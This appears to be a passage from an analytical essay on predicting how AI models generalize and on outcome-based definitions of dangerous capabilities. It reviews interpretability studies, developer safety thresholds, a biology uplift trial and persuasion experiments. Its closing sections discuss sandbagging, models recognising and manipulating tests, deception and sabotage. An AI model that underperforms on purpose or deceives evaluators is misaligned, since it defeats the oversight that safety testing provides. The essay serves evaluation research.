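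Their argument runs as follows.

1. Two systems can get the same scores on familiar inputs by different processes.
2. Different processes can give different answers on new kinds of input.
3. So nobody can predict performance on new kinds of input without knowing the process.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) argues that "behavior is not enough" to predict how well a model will generalize, because infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour.

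*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a task in which a small network reads a string of brackets and answers yes or no. The network could learn to count the brackets and answer yes if there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Or it could learn to check the nesting and answer yes only if the counts match and no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

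| String | Counting | Nesting | Type of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (()))) | No | No | Yes |
| ))(( | Yes | No | No |

The researchers trained 270 networks, and all of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the familiar types. On 1,000 strings like the last one in the table, 66 networks output "yes" every time, as counting requires. Another 28 output "no" at least 90% of the time, as nesting requires, and the rest fell in between.

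The example supports the first two steps of the argument, but the third doesn't follow from them, because a tester can have evidence besides scores on familiar inputs and knowledge of the process. For instance, she could give the network a few strings like ))(( and check its output.

### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found the same divergence with ordinary language data. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the last component, which turns BERT's output into a verdict. On a standard test with items like those in the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

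The researchers then gave the copies a diagnostic test called HANS, which includes sentence pairs for which certain shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the copies scored from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

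The copies' standard scores differed by 1.2 points, which could not have predicted a spread of 66 points. But results were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS. In the sixth, which contains the pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

McCoy and colleagues inferred the shortcut from wrong answers, without observing any process directly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported that the copies that did relatively well on word-overlap pairs and the copies that failed have parameters in separate "basins". Roughly, two copies share a basin if a researcher can gradually change one's parameters into the other's without errors rising along the way. In principle, a researcher could sort 98 of the copies by basin without giving them HANS, but would still need to test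 one copy from each basin to learn which basin was which.

### Taxi routes and planets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the next turn in directions for Manhattan taxi rides. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Both chose a legal turn nearly every time, and 97% of the first model's routes for new trips were the shortest possible.

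The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of rides that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Model trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

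Vafa and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's lack of a coherent street map, but the tests that led them to this view use only the model's outputs. One test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, when both trips have the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model, which also handled detours better, scored 0.50. The researchers also tried to read the taxi's current position from each model's internal state. This worked 91% of the time for the shortest-route model, so it gave little indication that the model would do badly on detours.

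The training data gave a better hint, because a model trained only on shortest routes has seen no examples of a taxi that has just gone the wrong way.

The second study is about planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. On systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law is

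$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the m's are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out distance altogether. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

Searching for formulas that fit inaccurate predictions will probably produce odd ones, so the five results don't necessarily mean that the transformer stored five laws. Vafa and colleagues claim only that it extrapolates as if it did. It clearly failed to learn the force law, but whether this matters depends on what the user wants to know. As they point out, Kepler predicted orbits with near-perfect precision before Newton explained them. Whatever its process, the transformer is excellent at predicting positions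 in more solar systems of the simulated kind, but poor at predicting forces. A user can discover this weakness by comparing a few of its force predictions with the true values.

### When the old score predicts the new one

With image classifiers, scores on familiar inputs often predict scores on new ones very well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their scores on images like those in their training with their scores on images from elsewhere. One comparison used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.2, a later set that other researchers assembled in much the same way. The models did worse on the later set, but after both scores were rescaled, a straight line fitted to 1,060 models accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the later score. For satellite images from later years, the figure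 was 98.4%.

The models on the CIFAR line work in very different ways. Some are modern neural networks, and others are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the training images and label a new image according to the stored ones it most resembles. Knowing which process a model used would barely have improved a prediction of its new score from its old one.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of how such a line could arise. Suppose that a classifier has to separate two clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and also pushes their centres in some random direction. For classifiers that draw a straight boundary,

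$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})$$

where a is accuracy and Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 88%, and one with 90% falls to about 82%. The approximation gets better as the number of dimensions grows, because a random push in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on.

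The theory requires the shift to be random with respect to the models, and the line can disappear when somebody who knows the models picks the shift. The shift in HANS wasn't random, because HANS uses sentences chosen to defeat shortcuts that models were expected to learn. The image results and the BERT results are therefore compatible.

The linear relationship can also fail when nobody is trying to make it fail. In one test, models looked for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that wasn't in their training data. The new samples differed mainly in staining and imaging. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures meant that the old score accounted for only 44% of the variation in the new one. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, the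 figure rose to 93%. Training on additional images from another source sometimes put models on a different line. Miller and colleagues can explain some of these exceptions afterwards, but they have no general rule for recognising them in advance.

Even if a dependable line relates models' old scores to their scores on the new inputs, researchers have to test a number of models on those inputs to find it. Only then can they use the line to predict the next model's result from its old score.

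### Testing on the new inputs

A tester who can get the new inputs and their correct answers can measure the model's accuracy on them directly. A random sample of 400 will usually give that accuracy to within five percentage points, whatever happens inside the model. GSM-Symbolic provides such a sample by changing the names and numbers in word problems. Zhou and colleagues used demand ratings to predict success on new benchmarks from results on old ones, also without examining the model's internals.

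A sample represents only the kind of input it comes from. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested language models from two families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several unfamiliar test sets during further training. After they removed the part of each score predicted by performance on familiar data, the remaining scores on two test sets could be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the model. A firm that has tested its model on handwritten invoices therefore shouldn't assume that the results also apply to invoices in Portuguese.

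Sampling also tends to miss rare inputs. If a model fails on one new input in 10,000, a sample of 400 has about a 4% chance of containing one of these failures. A sample also can't include inputs that an attacker will invent later, after studying the model.

### Predicting from a model's internals

In such cases, knowing the process would be valuable if it predicted what models do. Li and colleagues tested whether it does with their bracket networks. They looked inside each network while it processed familiar strings, and used what they saw to try to predict its answers to unfamiliar ones like ))((.

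They focused on attention heads, which control how much weight a network gives to each symbol. Some heads consistently singled out the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Such positions break the nesting rule, so a head that singles them out suggests that the network checks nesting. Among the two- and three-layer networks with a head like this, 96% later rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected most of them had no such head.

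As a baseline, the researchers used only the settings chosen before training: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, and the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The table shows how often rankings based on each kind of information placed a nesting network above one of another type. Guessing would give 50%.

| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, new settings |
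|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 85% | 73% |
| General statistics of attention | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings alone | 95% | 54% |

When the researchers already had results for networks with the same settings, the settings predicted performance better than the internal signals did. When the settings were new, predictions based on them were little better than guessing, while the internal signals kept some of their predictive value. This second comparison is rough, because only six combinations of settings produced both types of network. In another experiment, with 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions, a similar attention signal ranked 76% of pairs correctly.

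Other facts about training can predict how a model will generalize. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), small transformers first learned to write out intermediate steps, and the researchers then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. Even when the resulting models succeeded on familiar kinds of problem, they were far less likely to do well on new kinds than models that still wrote their steps. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that learned rules from examples in which each symbol always played the same role. Models with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed when the researchers reversed the roles, while models with larger vocabularies handled the reversal. A tester can use such findings without tracing a model's circuits, though she often won't have the necessary information about commercial models.

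Some internal signals in the bracket networks helped to predict a process that they were not part of. When Li and colleagues made the networks give every symbol equal weight, those with one type of nesting head rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings, as one would expect if the head helped to check nesting. Those with the other type rejected more, so their heads had been interfering with the rule even though they were a useful sign of it.

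Knowing the process on familiar inputs can mislead researchers about new ones. Equal weights reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, so a researcher who ran the experiment on those strings alone would have concluded that attention patterns barely mattered. Also, 18 of the one-layer networks classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this rule for the familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule survived from an early stage of training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

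The argument from divergence assumes that a system has one process and applies it to new inputs. A correct account of how these 18 networks handled familiar strings would have led to the wrong prediction about new inputs unless it also included the dormant rule.

### Evidence from larger models

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the internal states of the taxi models. Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's outputs and found impossible streets in it. Yet this 1.5-billion-parameter model contains an accurate map. At 99.6% of intersections, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the taxi's location from the model's internal state at least 90% of the time. Most of the model's mistakes come from failing to track the taxi's position on the map.

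They compared five models' scores on this measure with their success on a harsh detour test, in which the software often forces the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

| Training | Intersections readable from the internal state | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 63.1% |
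| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model that also predicts its own next internal state | 99.9% | 78.5% |

The measure separates the models that cope with detours from those that don't, but so does the type of training data, which anyone can know without examining the model's internals. The measure also doesn't account for the 14-point gap between the large and small random-walk models. Beckmann and colleagues also found that it rose with detour success during one model's training. That makes it a promising indicator, though they had the detour results for all of these models and didn't use the measure to predict how an untested one would perform.

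Their diagnosis of the failures is more useful than the indicator. The large model's record of its position becomes weak when the model has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its goal. These conditions hold in 0.1% of the situations in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in one of the harder tests. When the researchers artificially strengthened the record, success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Testers can therefore focus on long rides, and developers can add more of them to the training data.

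There is also some evidence from language models. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* links a model's success in transferring arithmetic between formats to the circuits those formats share. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who tried to predict a model's errors under simulated unfamiliar conditions. Internal features that affect the model's answers on familiar inputs predicted these errors better than features that don't. Looking for causes may therefore often be useful, even if a correlate was enough in the bracket networks.

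Predictors that use a model's internal states can also do worse on new kinds of input. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) describes software trained to recognise a language model's wrong answers from its internal states. When the training data was of a different kind from the test data, the software's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell by about 22% if it used the states themselves, and by about 12% if it used only how much the states vary from layer to layer. The drop may be smaller in the second case because the simpler signal carries less detail about any particular task.

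### Needed or only useful

Predicting performance on new kinds of input requires knowing the process only when no other evidence is enough, and that depends on the shift. A hospital considering a tumour classifier can test it on a few hundred of its own labelled slides without knowing how it works, though it would be unwise to rely on scores from other hospitals. A developer who adds a classifier to the thousand already on the CIFAR line doesn't need a new test, because she can predict the new score from the old one.

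Knowing the process helps most when the new inputs are likely to be ones on which two procedures disagree and the tester can't sample them properly. An attacker looks for such inputs on purpose, and rare ones can turn up after years of normal use. Even then, the best use of this knowledge may be to decide what to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model whose internals can be read as tracking a person's gender or as using the person's profession as a stand-in. The two readings imply different results on unfamiliar inputs, so testing a few sentences about, say, a female plumber could help to decide between them.

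Establishing a claim about every input in a range too large to test does require knowing the process. Anyone who knows that a machine adds by looking up 8,100 stored sums can predict that it will fail on three-digit numbers without trying any. A mathematician can prove from the code of a column-addition program that it will add numbers of any length, given enough memory. Nobody has such a complete account of how a large language model works. Researchers' partial accounts can give evidence about whether a model will succeed on new inputs, as an old score or a training history can, but the only way to learn how far to trust these accounts is to compare predictions based on them with results.

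A buyer who relies on evidence about a model's process is still using an outcome definition. She wants correct answers on next year's inputs and uses the process to predict whether she will get them, as a driving examiner can use a missed mirror check to predict unsafe driving. If the model then does well on those inputs by a procedure she distrusted, her prediction was wrong, and the model has the capability she was asking about.

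## Why claims about dangerous capabilities are usually framed as outcomes

People who worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon care mainly about outcomes. Developers of the most advanced models publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original idea as an if-then commitment, in which if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer has to introduce stricter protections, for example against misuse and theft. The condition in such a commitment nearly always describes an outcome.

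### Current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three areas. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of risk, so it needs safeguards even during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version in late October (*GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, Help Net Security, 2026).

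Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons, labeled CB-1 and CB-2. The table paraphrases the main thresholds of both companies.

| Threshold | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | A novice can create a known biological or chemical threat | The model helps meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 |
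| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training can make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model helps significantly |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish | In the second case, no human intervention |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team can develop and use a novel weapon with catastrophic potential | The team doesn't have to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists |
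| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack | No human intervention in the first case, and only a high-level goal in the second |
| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | In the second case, the model causes the speed-up, which lasts several months |
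| Anthropic, automated AI research | Models can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles its pace | Replacement costs at most five times as much, or automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling |

None of these thresholds requires a model to think in a particular way. "No human intervention" rules out outside help, as a ban on notes does in a memory test, but lets the model use any procedure of its own. To meet CB-2, a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which means doing the work they do for a team, though not necessarily in the same way. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But a model could give a team useful help without being able to replace a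 leading specialist, so the two wordings describe different outcomes.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to specifying a process, because it includes a cause. The rate of progress must double, and Anthropic must find it plausible that this is substantially due to automation, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain, then doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain (9²) in one year. The threshold requires evidence about how the company's research speeds up, but not about the computations inside a model. A model that tried millions of variations and one that had a few brilliant ideas could both meet it.

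The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, asks developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers largely set their own levels for these risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, also depends on legal thresholds for computing power. These thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model rather than on what the model can do, so they define neither an outcome nor a process.

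### Reasons for looking only at results

Claims about dangerous capabilities are usually framed as outcomes mainly because harm depends on the result rather than on how the model produced it. If a model gives an attacker a working method, the method is just as harmful if the model memorized it from its training data. This is a good reason to ignore process when deciding whether a danger exists, but a weaker one when choosing a safeguard. A developer can block web search to stop a model from finding attack code online, but that would not stop a model that can write the code itself.

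Defining a capability by its outcome also covers methods nobody has foreseen. A cybersecurity threshold that required a model to look for flaws as human experts do would miss a model that found them in a new way. But the tests may assume a particular method even when the definition does not. OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages, from ideation to release, and could miss a model whose main contribution was to make one stage unnecessary.

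Unforeseen harms are a bigger problem than unforeseen methods. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework "only applies to specific named and measurable things that might go wrong".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since given some support to this objection. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the logarithm of its models' perplexity fell below 0.8, which wasn't obvious in advance. Pachocki expects further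 abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Perplexity is also an outcome measure, and developers might be able to use it to predict that a model is likely to have new abilities, but not which ones.

Another argument for framing claims as outcomes is that outsiders can check results more easily than processes, though this is truer of some capabilities than others. Anyone with access to a model can test whether the attack code it writes works. Nobody can safely test whether a novice can make a weapon, so OpenAI uses proxies and makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic redacts its published risk reports, but promises a full external review at least when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model above the automated-research threshold. To check whether a model has crossed that threshold, an outsider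 would also need to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

Finally, a model can cause the same harm whether or not it "really reasons". In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If so, proving that Astra only matches patterns would not make a hospital with such a flaw in its software any safer. A sceptic who says Astra doesn't really reason might mean that it will fail against systems unlike those in the tests. That is a prediction about outcomes, and it would be rash for the hospital to rely on it before anyone had tested it.

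### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something close to the result in OpenAI's High threshold, substituting a virus that doesn't cause disease. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no methods, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

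The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it, to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

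Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides decent evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence that the models had no effect.

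The capability belongs partly to the people using the model. In the trial, five people finished with only the internet, and under OpenAI's threshold a model counts as dangerous only if it adds enough to what people could do without it. The result therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021, while the trial used the internet of 2025 without AI.

The outcome also depends on who is using the model. In the trial, participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences and reagents from the models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Trouble with prompting is part of what the trial should measure if the threat is a novice working alone, but it makes the model look safer than it is if someone more skilled might show the novice how to prompt it.

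The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, since they could work only 20 hours a week and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. The models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous answers, but they were mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and this warning applies even more to models released since.

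### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is easier to test than weapon-making because researchers can safely let an attempt succeed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with a non-political chat.

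| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p. The donations were real, so the experiment directly measured the outcome of interest, though on a small scale.

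The researchers also investigated how the models persuaded people. The models wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap in persuasion but left the models 4.1 points ahead. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor.

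This is evidence about process, but only about what appears in the conversation, not the model's internal computations. It helps us judge how far the result extends. For example, the models' lead might be smaller in a doorstep conversation, where nobody can say 294 words instantly.

The lead also shrank with time. In September 2026, the researchers contacted all the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their agreement, typically ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. A claim that AI out-persuades experts should therefore include how long after the conversation the effect was measured. The participants were also volunteers willing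 to chat for a median of 14 minutes, and many voters wouldn't be. The models included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, so newer models could do better.

Despite the quality of this evidence, OpenAI doesn't track persuasion in its framework. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It says the risks of persuasion don't fit its criteria, and it deals with them through rules on how people may use its products. But the EU's code includes harmful manipulation. Both documents use outcomes, but they disagree about which outcomes are serious enough to include.

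### When a model fails a dangerous test

A model that breaks into a well-protected system unaided has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better elicitation might have brought out the ability. OpenAI therefore tests with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, though it still treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

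Rare successes matter more in tests for dangerous capabilities than in most tests. A thousand straight failures can't rule out a success rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried another thousand times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and would probably notice when the attack worked. Such a model might lack the capability on Harding and Sharadin's account, but it would still be dangerous.

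Developers also have to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It did not conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September, after more tests. Saying that a capability can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying that the model has it, but it can be reason enough for precautions when a mistake would do great harm.

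Better elicitation may not help if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines sandbagging as the ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions" and so undermines the evaluations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes it as "intentionally underperforming". The first is close to an outcome definition, while the second also requires a specific cause, the model's intent.

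Suppose a model solves 20% of hacking problems in a test and 60% of similar problems in use. The test's software may have cut off long answers, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Both fit the first description, at least if the gap persists, but only holding back is intentional. The difference matters to the developer because repairing the software should fix the cut-off answers, but a model that recognises tests might hold back on the repaired test too.

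### Deception and awareness of being tested

Claims that a model deceives people or knows when it is being tested are partly about process. A false statement is deceptive only if the model produced it because it would mislead someone. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly said that it had carried a 1 while adding, but apparently not to fool anyone. Similarly, a model might behave differently in tests because it reacts to some quirk of their wording, without representing the situation as a test.

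Such claims appear in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems with enough access and enough capacity for "subterfuge" that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic wants developers to show, among other things, that their models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. OpenAI lists "undermining safeguards", which includes deception, among the areas it is still researching.

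One could reply that these are propensities (what a model tends to do) and not capabilities (what it can do). A locksmith, for example, can break into houses but has no tendency to. On this view, developers can define every dangerous capability by its outcome and deal with deception separately.

A tendency to deceive is a propensity rather than a capability, but propensities and capabilities can each be defined by outcome or by process. How often an agent deletes files without permission is an outcome-defined propensity. The ability to recognise a test is a process-defined capability if it means representing the situation as a test. OpenAI's definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards each cover "ability and propensity". The ability to deceive could be defined purely by results, as success in getting a human monitor to accept false statements, but this definition would include a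 model that misled the monitor by accident.

Separating capabilities from propensities also doesn't make claims of inability independent of propensities. To conclude from a failed test that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, a developer has to assume that the model wasn't holding back. She can't first check this by comparing its test results with its results in real use, because the purpose of the test is to find out whether real use would be safe. If the model can tell tests from real use, more tests of the same kind won't show whether it was holding back, and she needs evidence about why it failed.

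Developers expect this problem to grow. Anthropic warns that AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing", and plans to include research on models' internal workings in its alignment assessments. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, and expects current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable.

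OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes industry-wide thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to meet a standard for monitorability, which is how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Such a threshold would still depend on results, but permission to pass it could depend partly on how well developers can follow the process that produces those results.
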